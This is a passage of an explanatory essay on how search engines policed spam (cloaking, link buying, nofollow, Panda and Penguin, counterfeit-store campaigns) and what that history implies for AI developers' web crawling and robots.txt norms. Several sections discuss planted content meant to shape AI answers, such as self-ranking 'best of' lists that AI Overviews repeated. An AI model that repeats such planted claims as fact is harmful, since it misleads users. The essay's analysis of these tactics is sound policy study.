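# What the history of search spam policing suggests about norms for AI data collection

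## How search engines and AI developers collect web pages

Web search engines such as Google and Bing keep large databases of web pages and answer each query with a ranked list of links. A high ranking brings visitors and money, so some site owners have always tried to get one by trickery. Search spam is the industry's term for pages, links or techniques meant to deceive users or to manipulate a search engine into showing a site more prominently. For about thirty years, search engines have written rules against spam, penalized sites that broke them, and revised both the rules and the penalties.

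AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now collect web pages too, and they face similar trouble. Some people publish planted content, which is meant mainly to change what AI systems say rather than to inform readers. Many other publishers object to the collecting itself. Whether the search engines' methods would help with either problem depends on what a collector does with a page and what the page's owner gets in return.

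### One page in a search engine

A bicycle repair shop might publish a guide on its website to straightening a bent wheel, hoping that some readers will book a repair instead. There is no central register of web pages, so a search engine has to find the guide itself. Google divides this process into crawling, indexing and serving results, and not every page gets through all three stages.

Crawlers are programs that download web pages automatically. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, can find the guide through a link on a page that Google already knows or through a sitemap, a list of addresses that the shop submits. Software determines which sites Googlebot visits, how often, and how many pages it downloads. Google then runs each page's code in a recent version of the Chrome browser, because many sites load their text only when the code runs. Google may fetch a news homepage again within minutes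 but wait a month to return to a page that has not changed in years.

During indexing, Google analyses the guide's text, title and images and may store the results in its index, the database it uses to answer searches. It also groups pages with similar content and picks the one it finds most representative, so if a bigger site has copied the shop's guide, Google may not pick the original.

When somebody searches, Google's systems look through the index for matching pages and rank them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops, for example, returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google does not accept payment to rank pages higher in these results.

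The shop gets back a link, usually with a few lines of description, and the visitors who click on it. For some businesses, these visitors are a large part of the audience. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a January consultation paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that Google Search and Google's feed of suggested articles supplied 37% of online referrals to the news publishers that gave the CMA traffic data, more than all other outside sources together. This gives an idea of how much a business can depend on Google, but the figure comes from only 13 responses in one industry, so it is weak evidence about bicycle shops.

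### Robots.txt and the exchange behind it

The shop can turn crawlers away. In robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of its website, an owner lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of the site. A shop that wants to keep all crawlers out of its checkout pages, and OpenAI's training crawler out of everything, could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
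```

A crawler that finds its own name in a site's robots.txt file should follow the lines under that name, and any other crawler should follow the lines under the asterisk. If two rules cover the same address, the longer one applies, so an owner can block a whole site with one line and allow access to a single folder with another. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published these conventions as a formal protocol in September 2022 (Rijo, 2026). The same article, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, describes the latest attempt to extend them to AI.

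The file does not block crawlers, because the shop's server will still send the guide to any program that requests it. A refusal works only if the crawler's operator reads the file and complies. An owner who wants to block crawlers has to put the guide behind a login or reject connections from their known addresses. However, Anthropic warns that blocking its addresses may not secure a lasting opt-out, because its crawlers can then no longer read the robots.txt file that contains the refusal.

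Most site owners had good reason to let search crawlers in, because search engines sent them visitors and serving pages to a crawler cost little. There was no contract, and Google guarantees neither a place in the index nor any visitors. The two sides were also never equals. The CMA concluded that Google's position in search leaves publishers with "no realistic option" but to allow crawling. An owner may refuse at any time, but refusing harms the owner far more than it harms Google, which has billions of other pages. This imbalance gives a search engine leverage, the power to change another party's behaviour by withholding something that party needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

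### The same page at an AI developer

AI companies use web pages in three ways, and the bicycle shop fares differently in each.

The guide may become training data, the text and other material from which a model learns before its release. A crawler downloads it along with many other pages, and the developer filters the collection. During training, the model predicts each next fragment of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The finished model may explain well how to straighten a wheel, but it has no dependable record of which pages it learned this from, so its answer carries no link to the shop. The shop gets no visitors from the answer, and no payment unless it is important enough to negotiate one. The shop may also refuse too late. Anthropic treats a block on its training crawler as a sign that it should leave the site's future material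 out of its training datasets, but this commitment does not cover pages it collected earlier.

Retrieval is closer to search. The AI system looks up pages when a user asks a question and uses them in its answer, often with links. Developers usually run a separate crawler for this. A site that blocks OpenAI's search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a plain link to it. The shop can therefore benefit from allowing the crawler, but how much is less clear, since a reader who already has the instructions may not need the guide. Evidence from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its ordinary results, is discouraging for publishers. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, reports 2025 figures from the Pew Research Center. Users clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when a summary appeared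 and 15% when none did, and they clicked a source inside the summary 1% of the time. Searches that trigger a summary may differ from those that do not, so the summary need not account for the whole gap.

The last use is fetching a page on a user's behalf. Somebody gives an AI assistant the guide's address, or asks a question that leads the assistant to it, and the assistant opens the page. Companies disagree on whether robots.txt applies here. Anthropic lets sites refuse such visits. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. OpenAI listed its user-driven agent among those governed by robots.txt until it rewrote its documentation on 9 December 2025, as PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes. It now says the rules "may not apply". The shop never meets the user, who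 sees none of its offers, but the visit could still earn it something. Google's *Changelog* lists the addition in March 2026 of Google-Agent, which navigates sites and performs actions at a user's request, and an agent that can act on a website might in principle book the repair.

| Company | Training | Search and AI answers | Fetching for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User; robots.txt "may not apply" |
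| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User; a site can refuse it in robots.txt |
| Google | Google's existing crawlers; a site refuses under the name Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others; generally ignore robots.txt |

Googlebot is a mixed-use crawler, which means it gathers pages both for a search index and for AI training. Google-Extended is a name that Google looks for in robots.txt, with no crawler of its own, to decide what it may do with pages its other crawlers have fetched. Site owners can use it to keep their pages out of the training of future Gemini models without affecting their place in Google Search, but it does not control the summaries at the top of the search page. When the CMA examined the controls in January 2026, owners could avoid those summaries by leaving the index, which also removed their search listing, or by forbidding Google to show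 any extract from the page. Forbidding extracts also removes the description from the ordinary listing. Google research published in 2019, before the summaries existed, found that showing roughly that little detail cut traffic to publishers by 45%.

On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features and gave it nine months to comply. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) also bars Google from undermining that choice through its rankings. The regulator evidently thought that a right to refuse was of little use to publishers if using it meant losing search visitors.

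### Two sets of norms

Some norms govern what publishers may show to machines. Search engines wrote these as spam rules and punished violations themselves. Other norms, including robots.txt, govern what collectors may take and how. Anthropic, for instance, has committed not to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that screen out automated visitors, and Google slows its crawling when a site struggles to respond. Under the web's early bargain, nobody was responsible for punishing a crawler that ignored robots.txt.

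Showing a crawler one thing and human visitors another would ordinarily raise suspicion of spam. But Google lets a newspaper give Googlebot a full article while readers see a login screen, provided the newspaper permits the crawling and labels the page properly. Google gets to collect the article in exchange for allowing this unusual way of publishing, so each side has something the other wants. It is much harder to say what publishers want from those who collect training data, apart from money or being left alone.

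### When an owner follows a rule

The economics of crime supplies a simple way to compare the two situations. An owner who cares only about money follows a rule when

p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught, L the loss if caught, and G the gain from breaking the rule, which the owner is assumed to keep either way. Real owners also follow rules from habit, conscience or worry about their reputation, so the condition describes the tempted ones.

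Suppose the bicycle shop could make an extra £5,000 by buying links to its guide, and the search engine catches one in ten link buyers. The penalty would have to cost the shop more than £50,000 to deter it. If search visitors are worth £4,000 a month to the shop, removal from the results for a whole year would cost it £48,000. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected loss is £4,800, so buying links would still leave the shop £200 better off on average.

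The search engine can deter more manipulation by catching more cheats or punishing them harder, but L can never exceed the value of the visitors the engine would otherwise have sent. It can also neutralise a manipulation, making it worthless without punishing the site, for example by ignoring bought links. If the engine cancels four fifths of the benefit, G falls to £1,000, and removal for three months, a loss of £12,000, is then enough to deter the site.

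Unlike a search engine, a developer gathering training data can impose almost no loss on the shop, so the maximum value of L is close to zero. Training sends the shop no visitors, so the developer has none to withhold. The developer can leave the shop's pages out of its next dataset, but many publishers are asking for exactly that. Someone who has planted content would mind being excluded, but would lose only the influence they hoped to gain and end up about where they started. Exclusion therefore reduces G, the gain from planting content, without increasing L.

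### The argument under test

The comparison suggests an argument about AI data in two premises and a conclusion:

- **(A)** Search engines won compliance mainly because they could take visitors away.
- **(B)** A developer gathering training data has nothing comparable to take away.
- **(C)** So norms against planted content will bind only if another body supplies the consequence.

Premise A is a historical claim that depends heavily on the word "mainly". Spam might have declined where it did because search engines got better at ignoring it, in which case the threat of lost visitors deserves less credit. The record of particular penalties, and of what spammers did after each one, should help distinguish the two explanations.

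Premise B is strongest for companies that only train models, but few large developers now do only that. OpenAI and Anthropic run search crawlers whose results can bring a site readers, and Google owns the search engine that many publishers depend on. Such a company might punish a site for planting content in one product by sending it fewer visitors from another, if it could trace the content to the site and was willing to connect the two.

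The step to C also has a gap. If a developer filtered planted content well enough, nobody would have much reason to plant it, even without an outside body to punish them. The norm would still not bind in the sense of C, because publishers would be abandoning a tactic that no longer worked rather than obeying a rule. The difference may hardly matter to a developer worried about its data. It matters more if filters miss a lot, because publishers would face no penalty for the planted content that gets through.

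## What search engines counted as manipulation

The bicycle shop example assumes that the owner knows buying links is against the rules. Search engines had few written rules in the mid-1990s, and they wrote most of their later ones in response to tricks that already worked. Google now lists sixteen kinds of spam, many of which began when site owners learned to fake a signal that the search engine relied on.

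### Words on the page

Early engines such as AltaVista, which opened in 1995, ranked pages largely by the words they contained. A page that mentioned bicycle wheels several times was probably about bicycle wheels, until site owners began repeating popular search terms to rank higher, a practice known as keyword stuffing. The repetition was unpleasant to read, so many owners hid it from visitors, for example by setting white text on a white background.

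Google forbids keyword stuffing and hidden text. Keyword stuffing is filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings, such as by listing every city where a business would like to appear in search results. Hidden text is text that people cannot easily see and that a site includes solely to manipulate search engines. Even an accurate, well-written paragraph can break this rule if it is hidden, because the page would rank for something its visitors never read.

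### Two versions of a page

A search engine also has to assume that visitors will get the same page its crawler got. Crawlers usually identify themselves when they request a page, so a site can recognise one and send it a different page from the one visitors see, which is called cloaking. In Google's example, the engine receives a page about travel destinations while visitors see one about discount drugs. Spammers often combined cloaking with doorway pages, which exist to rank for particular searches and pass the visitor on to another site. Google forbids cloaking meant to manipulate rankings and mislead users, and it forbids doorways that are less useful than the page they lead to.

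By 2006 spammers were hiding from investigators as well as from crawlers. For *A Quantitative Study of Forum Spamming Using Context-based Analysis*, Niu, Wang and colleagues opened thousands of blogs in a real web browser and recorded which other sites each one contacted. They identified 8.1% of 13,389 active blogs sampled from Google's Blogspot service as spam, which is a minimum because the method caught only blogs that redirected visitors or loaded their content from a spammer's site. Three in five of these spam blogs behaved differently towards visitors who arrived from a search engine. A handbag site that used the same trick showed advertising to searchers and a fake "Account is suspended" notice to anyone who came directly.

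### Links and the nofollow agreement

Google, founded in 1998, treated a link from one page to another as a recommendation and ranked pages partly by the links they received. Links were harder to fake than keywords because they came from other people's sites, but those people could be paid to add them. Google now forbids creating links primarily to manipulate rankings. The rule covers links given in return for cash, goods or services, such as a free product sent to a reviewer for an article with a link, and "excessive" exchanges between sites that agree to link to each other. The best-known offender is the American retailer JC Penney. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, describes how links from irrelevant pages raised the chain's ranking just before the holiday shopping season, until The New York Times exposed the scheme in 2011.

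Spammers who did not want to pay could use blogs, where anyone could leave a comment and software could leave thousands. Search engines counted the links in those comments. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005), published on 18 January, proposed that blog software add the attribute `rel="nofollow"` to every link a visitor left, and Google would give those links no credit. This only neutralised the links, since Google said the tag was not a "negative vote" against the blog and proposed no penalty for the spammer.

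Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN backed the same tag that day. The Signpost's *Wikipedia ponders joining search engines in fight against spam* (2005) reports that Google applied it immediately, Yahoo promised it within weeks, and MSN planned to follow when it moved to its own search technology later in the year. The three companies competed for users, but supporting the tag took little effort, and with a common tag, software makers did not have to write three. Google's announcement named ten supporters among blogging services and related software, including WordPress. *Preventing Comment Spam* (Downes, 2005) reports that people on the discussion lists doubted the tag would reduce spam but liked that the industry had agreed on a standard.

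The doubts about nofollow were justified. In September 2005, Niu and colleagues set up three test blogs that ran on WordPress. Within about a year the blogs had received 41,100 comments, of which two were legitimate. The researchers did not examine nofollow, but WordPress had adopted it, so the links were probably worthless at Google, and spammers posted them anyway. *TrackBack Spam* (Bursztein, Lam and Mitchell, 2009) cites figures from the spam filter Akismet, which in April 2009 was blocking around 15 million spam trackbacks a day, compared with 1.8 million real ones. Trackbacks are automatic notices that one blog has linked to another, and Google had named them in 2005 as a place to use the tag. Nofollow clearly did not end spam. It may have slowed its growth, but nobody can compare these numbers with a web that never had nofollow.

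Tim Starling, a developer of the software behind Wikipedia, had predicted this, arguing that the tag would work only if everyone used it because spammers "couldn't be bothered checking" which sites did. The condition p × L > G leaves out the cost of an attempt, which is almost nothing for an automated comment. A spammer who faces no penalty stops only when the gain falls below this cost, so a few blogs without the tag were enough to make spamming every blog worthwhile. Some spammers also wanted readers more than rankings, and nofollow does not stop people from clicking links. Every address that Bursztein and colleagues tested from their trackback spam led to a fake video page that tried to install malware.

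The agreement did more for the search engines than for the bloggers, who still had to delete the comments. It also gave sites a tag for links they did not vouch for, and Google soon recommended using it for advertisements. But after Wikipedia applied the tag to all its external links in January 2007, legitimate websites complained that they had lost credit they deserved, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019).

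Google also lost information by ignoring the links. Google (2019) announced that it would now treat nofollow as a hint, partly because looking at all links helps it recognise unnatural patterns. It said it would generally continue to ignore such links for ranking. Google changed the tag's meaning alone, although the three engines had endorsed it together.

### Cheap pages and borrowed reputations

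Around 2010, companies that critics called content farms paid freelancers a few dollars an article to answer whatever people were typing into search engines. Their pages closely matched popular searches and benefited from being on large sites with many links. The existing rules hardly applied to them, because the text was visible, original in the narrow sense, and written by people. In February 2011, Google responded with a change to its ranking systems, later known as Panda, that moved low-quality sites down in the results. It treated the farms as a quality problem that ranking could solve and did not ban them.

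Generative AI made such pages even easier to produce. In March 2024, Google named three new kinds of spam, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

Google's 2024 policy defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages of content primarily to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, "no matter how it's created". The older rule concerned automatically generated text, whereas the new one covers content farms staffed by people and may spare useful pages made by software. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, in June 2025 the company deleted a section about blocking all automatically translated pages, to match the 2024 policy.

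Expired domain abuse exploits the reputation a web address keeps after its owner lets it lapse. A spammer buys the address and fills it with unrelated pages that would rank poorly on a new site. Google gives the example of casino content on a former elementary school site. Google forbids this when the main aim is to manipulate rankings and the pages offer users little or nothing.

The third rule, on site reputation, covers sites that are still operating. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. Publishers realised they could sell this advantage to other companies, for example by letting one run a section of casino reviews or discount codes under the publisher's address. Google forbids third-party content that appears on a site mainly because of the ranking signals the host has already earned.

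Google has had trouble deciding how much the host's involvement should matter. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Google defined "close oversight" as the host directly producing unique content through its own staff or freelancers. In November it widened the rule so that oversight no longer excused a section that exploited the host's reputation. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), issued in August after discussions with the European Commission, clarified the criteria again, and Google's reviewers now consider whether the host contributed enough for the content to count as part of its site. The update also limited the penalty to results shown to searchers outside the European Economic Area.

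### Four tests

These rules combine four tests in different ways: the purpose of a practice, whether people and crawlers see different things, whether the content has value to a reader, and how much of it someone produces. All the definitions below refer to purpose, some more strongly than others.

| Practice | Purpose, in Google's words | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | "solely to manipulate search engines" | People cannot easily see it |
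| Cloaking | "intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users" | People and search engines get different content |
| Link spam | "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings" | Nothing, though several examples involve scale |
| Expired domains | "primarily to manipulate search rankings" | Little or no value to users |
| Scaled content | "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings" | Many pages that do not help users |
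| Site reputation | "mainly because of that host's already-established ranking signals" | Somebody other than the host supplied the content |

A crawler cannot observe a page's purpose, so in practice the other tests often serve as evidence of it. The easiest to check by machine is whether a page shows different content to different visitors. Niu and colleagues visited suspicious pages twice, once disguised as a searcher and once not, and compared the results. The number of similar pages is easy to count but proves little alone, since a dictionary or a railway timetable also needs thousands of them. Value takes judgement, and a dull guide to bicycle wheels may be the honest work of a poor writer.

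### Hard cases in Google's policy

Google permits newspaper paywalls, although its crawler sees text that non-subscribers can't, as long as the crawler sees the same text as a subscriber. It also permits collapsible text, which opens when a visitor clicks on a heading, and text that only screen readers can detect, if it is there to help the people who use them. These cases depend on whether the content is really meant for some human reader, even if others never see it. White text on a white background is not meant for any reader, so it counts as manipulation.

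Google accepts buying and selling links as a normal part of the web's economy, but it forbids selling influence over rankings. Sites must therefore mark each paid link with `nofollow` or the newer attribute `sponsored`. Both attributes sit in the page's code, so a page that breaks the rule can look identical to one that follows it. Google said in 2019 that if a site labelled an unpaid link as sponsored, the linked page would at most lose some credit, whereas leaving a paid link unlabelled could bring a penalty.

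Coupon sections are a hard case for Google's site reputation rule, and Google has explained its reasoning at length. It would probably not act against a publisher whose discount codes come from a specialist partner if the section is easy to reach from the homepage, the publisher takes editorial responsibility, and its articles refer to some of the codes. It would probably act against an unsigned article on a business publication that promotes CBD oil sellers, copies a marketplace's text and has no link from the rest of the site. Reviewers look at design, quality, authorship and whether the same material appears elsewhere, and Google says none of these factors is necessary or sufficient.

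The CBD article is easy to condemn. The coupon section is harder to judge, because some of its codes may be available elsewhere and it presumably still ranks better under a famous name than it would alone. Google's justification is that the publisher has made the section its own. A publisher could do much of that with a designer, a disclaimer and a contact form, so the test may partly measure how much effort a site has put into making the section look integrated. Still, a publisher that must edit and answer for every rented section will probably rent out fewer of them.

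### How optimisers judged it

Malte Ziewitz, who did fieldwork with search engine optimisation (SEO) consultants in the UK, describes their position in his essay *Shady Cultures*. Search engines generally tolerate the trade but penalise sites that they think have gone too far, so consultants are always trying to work out where the limit is. Ziewitz contrasts paying to build an audience that links to a website, which counts as proper participation, with paying for the links, which counts as gaming the system.

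The bicycle shop could spend £5,000 on free repair workshops and hope that local cycling blogs mention them, or it could pay the blogs £5,000. It might want the same links in both cases. The workshops are acceptable because each blogger can ignore them and because cyclists get their bikes repaired. Gillespie (2017) describes the problem for search engines as separating "genuine patterns of participation" from tactical efforts to approximate them. A shop that runs workshops to get links is doing a little of both.

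Ziewitz calls the labour of dealing with such ambiguity "ethical work". According to Kozlowska, he argues that designers and policymakers should stop sorting users into good and bad ones and consider how much of this work a ranking system requires of them. Kozlowska, then a sociologist at Microsoft, also asks whether trading links is more acceptable for a struggling small business than for JC Penney. Google's rule against "excessive" link trading has no exemption for size, and the small business's consultant must guess what "excessive" means.

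Consultants disagreed about what counted as manipulation. When Wikipedia adopted nofollow throughout, Search Engine Watch's *Wikipedia external links now nofollow* (2007) complained that people seeking legitimate links were "being lumped together with spammers". Rand Fishkin, who built links professionally, supported the decision.

Ziewitz's fieldwork is good evidence of how optimisation consultants reason, but it cannot show how much of their work is ambiguous, and they benefit somewhat from a wide grey area. The 41,098 spam comments on the test blogs were not ambiguous. Hard judgements seem to arise mostly where a permitted practice differs from a forbidden one only in its purpose, as is often the case with links.

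### The wording of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Google revised its definition of spam to state explicitly that manipulating its systems includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The phrase covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Google described the change as a clarification that its spam policies apply to all of Google Search, and PPC Land agrees that it introduced no new rules.

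Google explained in a guide that its AI features find pages through its ordinary index and ranking systems. A site that cloaks or buys links to get into an AI answer is therefore breaking rules that already existed. The guide also warns against making a separate page for every way a question might be phrased, if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. But Google's formal definition of scaled content abuse still mentions only rankings.

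Other tactics fit the older rules less well. PPC Land reports that in 2025 companies were publishing articles that named them the best in their field, and that AI Overviews repeated the claim. Suppose the bicycle shop writes a list of the ten best repair shops in town and puts itself first. The list is a single page, people and crawlers see the same text, and a cyclist might find it useful. It doesn't clearly match any of the sixteen listed practices. But if the shop wrote it mainly to change the AI answer, it seems to fall within the new definition, and Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam it detects.

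Google's position on paid mentions is even less clear. Its guide says only that seeking "inauthentic 'mentions'" of a business on other sites "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land treats this statement as part of the spam policies, but it appears only in the guide and reads as advice. Lily Ray, an SEO executive, asked the same day whether it covered mentions that companies pay for or trade. For links, Google could tell sites to mark the paid ones with the `nofollow` or `sponsored` attribute. Those attributes attach only to links, so a site paid to mention a company in plain text cannot use them to tell Google about the payment.

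## Which penalties changed spammers' behaviour

When a site buys links, Google can lower it in search results, remove it, warn searchers about it, or ignore the links and leave the site alone. Google has published many figures on how often it acts but few on how spammers reacted. To find out, researchers placed fake orders with counterfeiters, ran thousands of searches and, in one case, infiltrated a network of hacked websites.

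### From detection to penalty

Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* reports that the company's software recognises most spammy pages automatically and keeps them from ranking well. Google's two best-known automatic demotions are Panda, the 2011 change that lowered content farms' rankings, and Penguin, which it launched on 24 April 2012 against keyword stuffing and unnatural links. Search Engine Journal's *Google Algorithm Updates & Changes* records Google's estimate that Penguin would affect 3.1% of English searches.

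Google did not notify the owners of sites that Panda or Penguin demoted. Owners could only improve their pages and wait for the software to assess them again. Google refreshed Panda fourteen times in 2012, but it refreshed Penguin only twice that year after its April launch, in late May and early October. After the May refresh, some sites that had cleaned up their links recovered, and others that had escaped in April dropped.

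Waiting for a refresh could cost a site more than its bought links had earned. Suppose Penguin demoted the bicycle shop in April 2012 and the shop finished removing its bought links in June, too late for the May refresh. It would have had to wait until October, more than five months after the demotion. If it lost all its search visitors, worth £4,000 a month, it would have lost over £20,000, compared with the £5,000 it had hoped to gain. With those figures, buying links loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in four.

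Google's reviewers look for spam that its software has missed. When they find a violation, Google can take a manual action, demoting the content or removing it from the results. It is more likely to remove material that could harm visitors, such as hacked pages that spread malware. The owner gets a notice in Search Console, Google's service for website owners, and can fix the problem and ask Google to reconsider. Google allows this partly because some owners break the rules by accident and others have been hacked. It also uses its reviewers' findings to improve the software, so one manual action can lead to many automatic demotions.

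Since 2010 Google has also added the words "This site may be hacked" to some results. According to Wang, Der and colleagues in *Search + Seizure* (2014), the label is meant to warn searchers and to give innocent owners a reason to discover the break-in and clean their sites. It is milder than Google's treatment of sites that spread malware, because searchers can click straight through to a labelled site but see a full-page warning before reaching one that spreads malware.

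Google softened its treatment of bad links in 2016. Google's *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (23 September 2016) announced that Penguin would reassess pages soon after Google crawled them, so owners no longer had to wait for a refresh. Penguin would also lower the value of the spam itself "rather than affecting ranking of the whole site". Both changes were among site owners' top requests.

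For the bicycle shop, this meant that bought links would usually stop helping but do no further harm. Google gave up some deterrence, since a shop that risks only the price of the links has little reason not to try. In return, Google could tolerate more mistakes, because ignoring a good link does its owner little harm, while demoting an innocent site can ruin a business. Owners don't control who links to their sites, and under the old system a competitor could in principle have bought bad links to get a site demoted. Google kept manual penalties in reserve, and in 2019 it was still warning that unlabelled paid links could lead to one.

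| Measure | What the site loses | Notice to the owner | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic demotion | Visitors, sometimes to the whole site | None | Improve the site and wait |
| Manual action | Visitors, or its place in the results | Yes, in Search Console | Fix the problem and request reconsideration |
| "Hacked" label | Visitors who heed the warning | The label, and sometimes a notice | Remove the hackers' code |
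| Ignoring links | The benefit of the links | None | None needed |

### What Google's counts can show

Google first charted its manual actions against spam in 2013, with data going back to August 2004. Search Engine Land's *Google Charts "Manual Actions" Against Spam In Search For First Time* reports a peak of 553,994 in June 2011. Most of the recent actions were for "pure spam", such as gibberish generated by software, and hacked sites came second. Relatively few were for unnatural links, although these had received huge attention the year before.

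Google later published the number of notices it sent each year:

| Year | Notices about manual actions |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.3 million |
| 2016 | 9 million |
| 2017 | 6 million |
| 2018 | 4 million |
| 2019 | 4.3 million |
| 2020 | 2.9 million |

The figures for the first three years come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Spam*, which raises the possibility that Google had changed how it classified the messages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* (2021) reports that Google attributed the low number in 2020 to its algorithms dealing with more of the spam. This is plausible, since Google found 40 billion spammy pages a day that year, up from 25 billion in 2019, according to Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report*.

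Later reports gave ratios instead. Google (2023) stated that SpamBrain, its machine-learning system for spam, had detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021 and had become better at spotting spam on its first visit to a page, which keeps the page out of Google's index. Google did not state in the report how many notices it had sent.

These numbers are hard to interpret as evidence of deterrence. A fall in notices could mean that fewer owners broke the rules, that software replaced reviewers, or that Google changed how it counted. A rise in detected spam could mean better detection or more spam. The notice count also leaves out automatic demotions, and Google has not said how many different sites received notices.

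Google's best-known statistic is that more than 99% of visits from its search results are free of spam. It has used roughly the same figure since 2019, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 2021 Web Spam Report* (2022) points out, even though the amount of spam it detects has multiplied. The figure presumably leaves out spam that Google fails to recognise. It also counts visits rather than pages, so spam sites that nobody clicks on do not affect it, however many there are.

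None of this shows what happened to owners after a penalty. The closest figure is from the report for 2015, when the number of sites that went through a clean-up "towards a successful reconsideration process" rose by 33%, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2016). When Google first charted reconsideration requests, it did not publish the share that succeeded. European transparency rules do not provide this information for Bing either. Microsoft counted 31 orders from European authorities to act against illegal content in one reporting period, but the category it counted excludes the owners of websites that Bing only indexes.

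Google has kept releasing spam updates in 2026 but has not published comparable numbers. *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (Southern, 2026) called that update the second of the year, and two more followed by the autumn. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the latest finished on 8 October after about two weeks, whereas the previous few had taken two days. Some optimisers also noticed more manual actions around then, according to *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026). Such reports can be the first sign of a real change, but people who have just been penalised are more likely to talk about penalties.

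### Demotion and spammers' income

Google's February 2011 change came during a study by Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011), *Fashion Crimes*, for which they had been collecting Google and Yahoo results for trending searches since July 2010. They used a classifier and manual checks to identify 629 sites that existed only to show advertisements. Most of these sites copied or reused text from elsewhere. On one, only eight words of the article fitted on the screen among the ads.

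Before the change, 3.1% of Google's top ten results for trending searches led to such sites. A month later the share had settled at 0.47%. Yahoo's share also fell, from 2.0% to 0.56%, although Google's change did not apply to Yahoo, so the drop on Google is not decisive evidence that the change worked. The researchers found Yahoo's drop curious and did not explain it. Some operators may have abandoned their sites, or Microsoft, which supplied Yahoo's results, may have made its own change.

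The number of visitors is a better measure, because the top result for a popular search matters far more than the tenth result for an obscure one. Moore and colleagues estimated visits by multiplying each search's popularity by the share of people who normally click on a result in a given position. Monthly visits from Google fell by 47%, while visits from Yahoo and Bing rose by 11%, which makes it fairly likely that Google's change caused most of the drop.

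The researchers also estimated that each visit earned about 2.3 cents, assuming that 2% of visitors clicked on an advertisement and that advertisers paid typical prices. On that estimate, the sites' combined income fell from about $106,000 a month to $74,000. The researchers did not see the operators' accounts, and their data end two months after the change, which is too soon to know whether the income recovered.

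Demotion may also have made fraud more attractive to spammers. Some criminals used trending searches to sell fake antivirus software, which warns of imaginary infections and charges for removing them. About 2.16% of the people who saw it paid, at an average of $58. Each visit was therefore worth about $1.25, more than fifty times as much as a visit to a page of advertisements. An operator who lost nearly all their traffic could in theory earn as much as before by switching to fraud. Moore and colleagues warned of this but did not observe anyone switching.

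Wang, Der and colleagues had better evidence on income, because they could estimate spammers' sales. From November 2013 to July 2014 they searched Google every day for terms related to sixteen luxury brands and product types, including Louis Vuitton and watches. They recorded the top 100 results for each term and checked which pages were cloaked. They found 2.7 million results that led shoppers to stores selling counterfeits. About 27,000 doorway sites, many of them hacked, redirected visitors to 7,484 stores. The researchers traced over half of the results to 52 separate campaigns.

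To estimate sales, the researchers placed test orders and abandoned them at the payment page. The stores numbered orders consecutively, so if one test order was number 1,000 and the next, a week later, was number 1,120, customers had started at most 119 orders in between. Some of those customers also left before paying, so the method overestimates sales, but it shows when they rise or fall.

In the four campaigns the researchers examined closely, orders tended to rise and fall with the campaign's visibility in Google. The clearest case was the campaign they called KEY, which had the most doorway sites. In December 2013 most of its pages dropped out of the top 100 results, and Google labelled half of the remainder as hacked. Orders fell soon afterwards, and the stores then stopped processing them. The researchers could not tell whether Google had driven the campaign out of business or its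 operators had stopped promoting it for some other reason.

Demoting a campaign's pages out of the top ten results may not be enough to reduce its sales. During most of March 2014, another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and orders at its stores stayed high. Most people click on the first few links, but someone looking for cheap counterfeit headphones may keep scrolling.

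Bradshaw (2019), in *Disinformation optimised*, found that demotion could affect political sites too. She tracked 29 junk news sites between January 2016 and March 2019 and concluded that Google's changes had a significant effect on how easily people could find them through search. The changes helped searchers, but that does not mean the publishers changed their behaviour.

### Labels, seizures and replacement sites

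The warning labels did much less than demotion in the market for counterfeits. Google labelled only 2.5% of the results that led to counterfeit stores, mainly because it had not found most of the hacked sites. It also typically labelled just a hacked site's homepage, but labelling every result from the sites it knew to be hacked would have raised the share to only about 3.7%.

Google was also slow to add the labels, taking between 13 and 32 days on average in the cases the researchers could date. A campaign's busiest period lasted 51 days on average, so a doorway could bring in customers for much of that time without a warning.

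For trending searches, a two-day delay was enough. *Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013) studied a network of hacked websites that one operator controlled. The researchers contacted about forty owners of infected sites before one sent them the hackers' code, then wrote software to impersonate a member of the network. The network averaged 695 active sites, far fewer than the networks that send email spam, yet for ten days in April 2011 it supplied 58% of the cloaked results the researchers found for trending searches.

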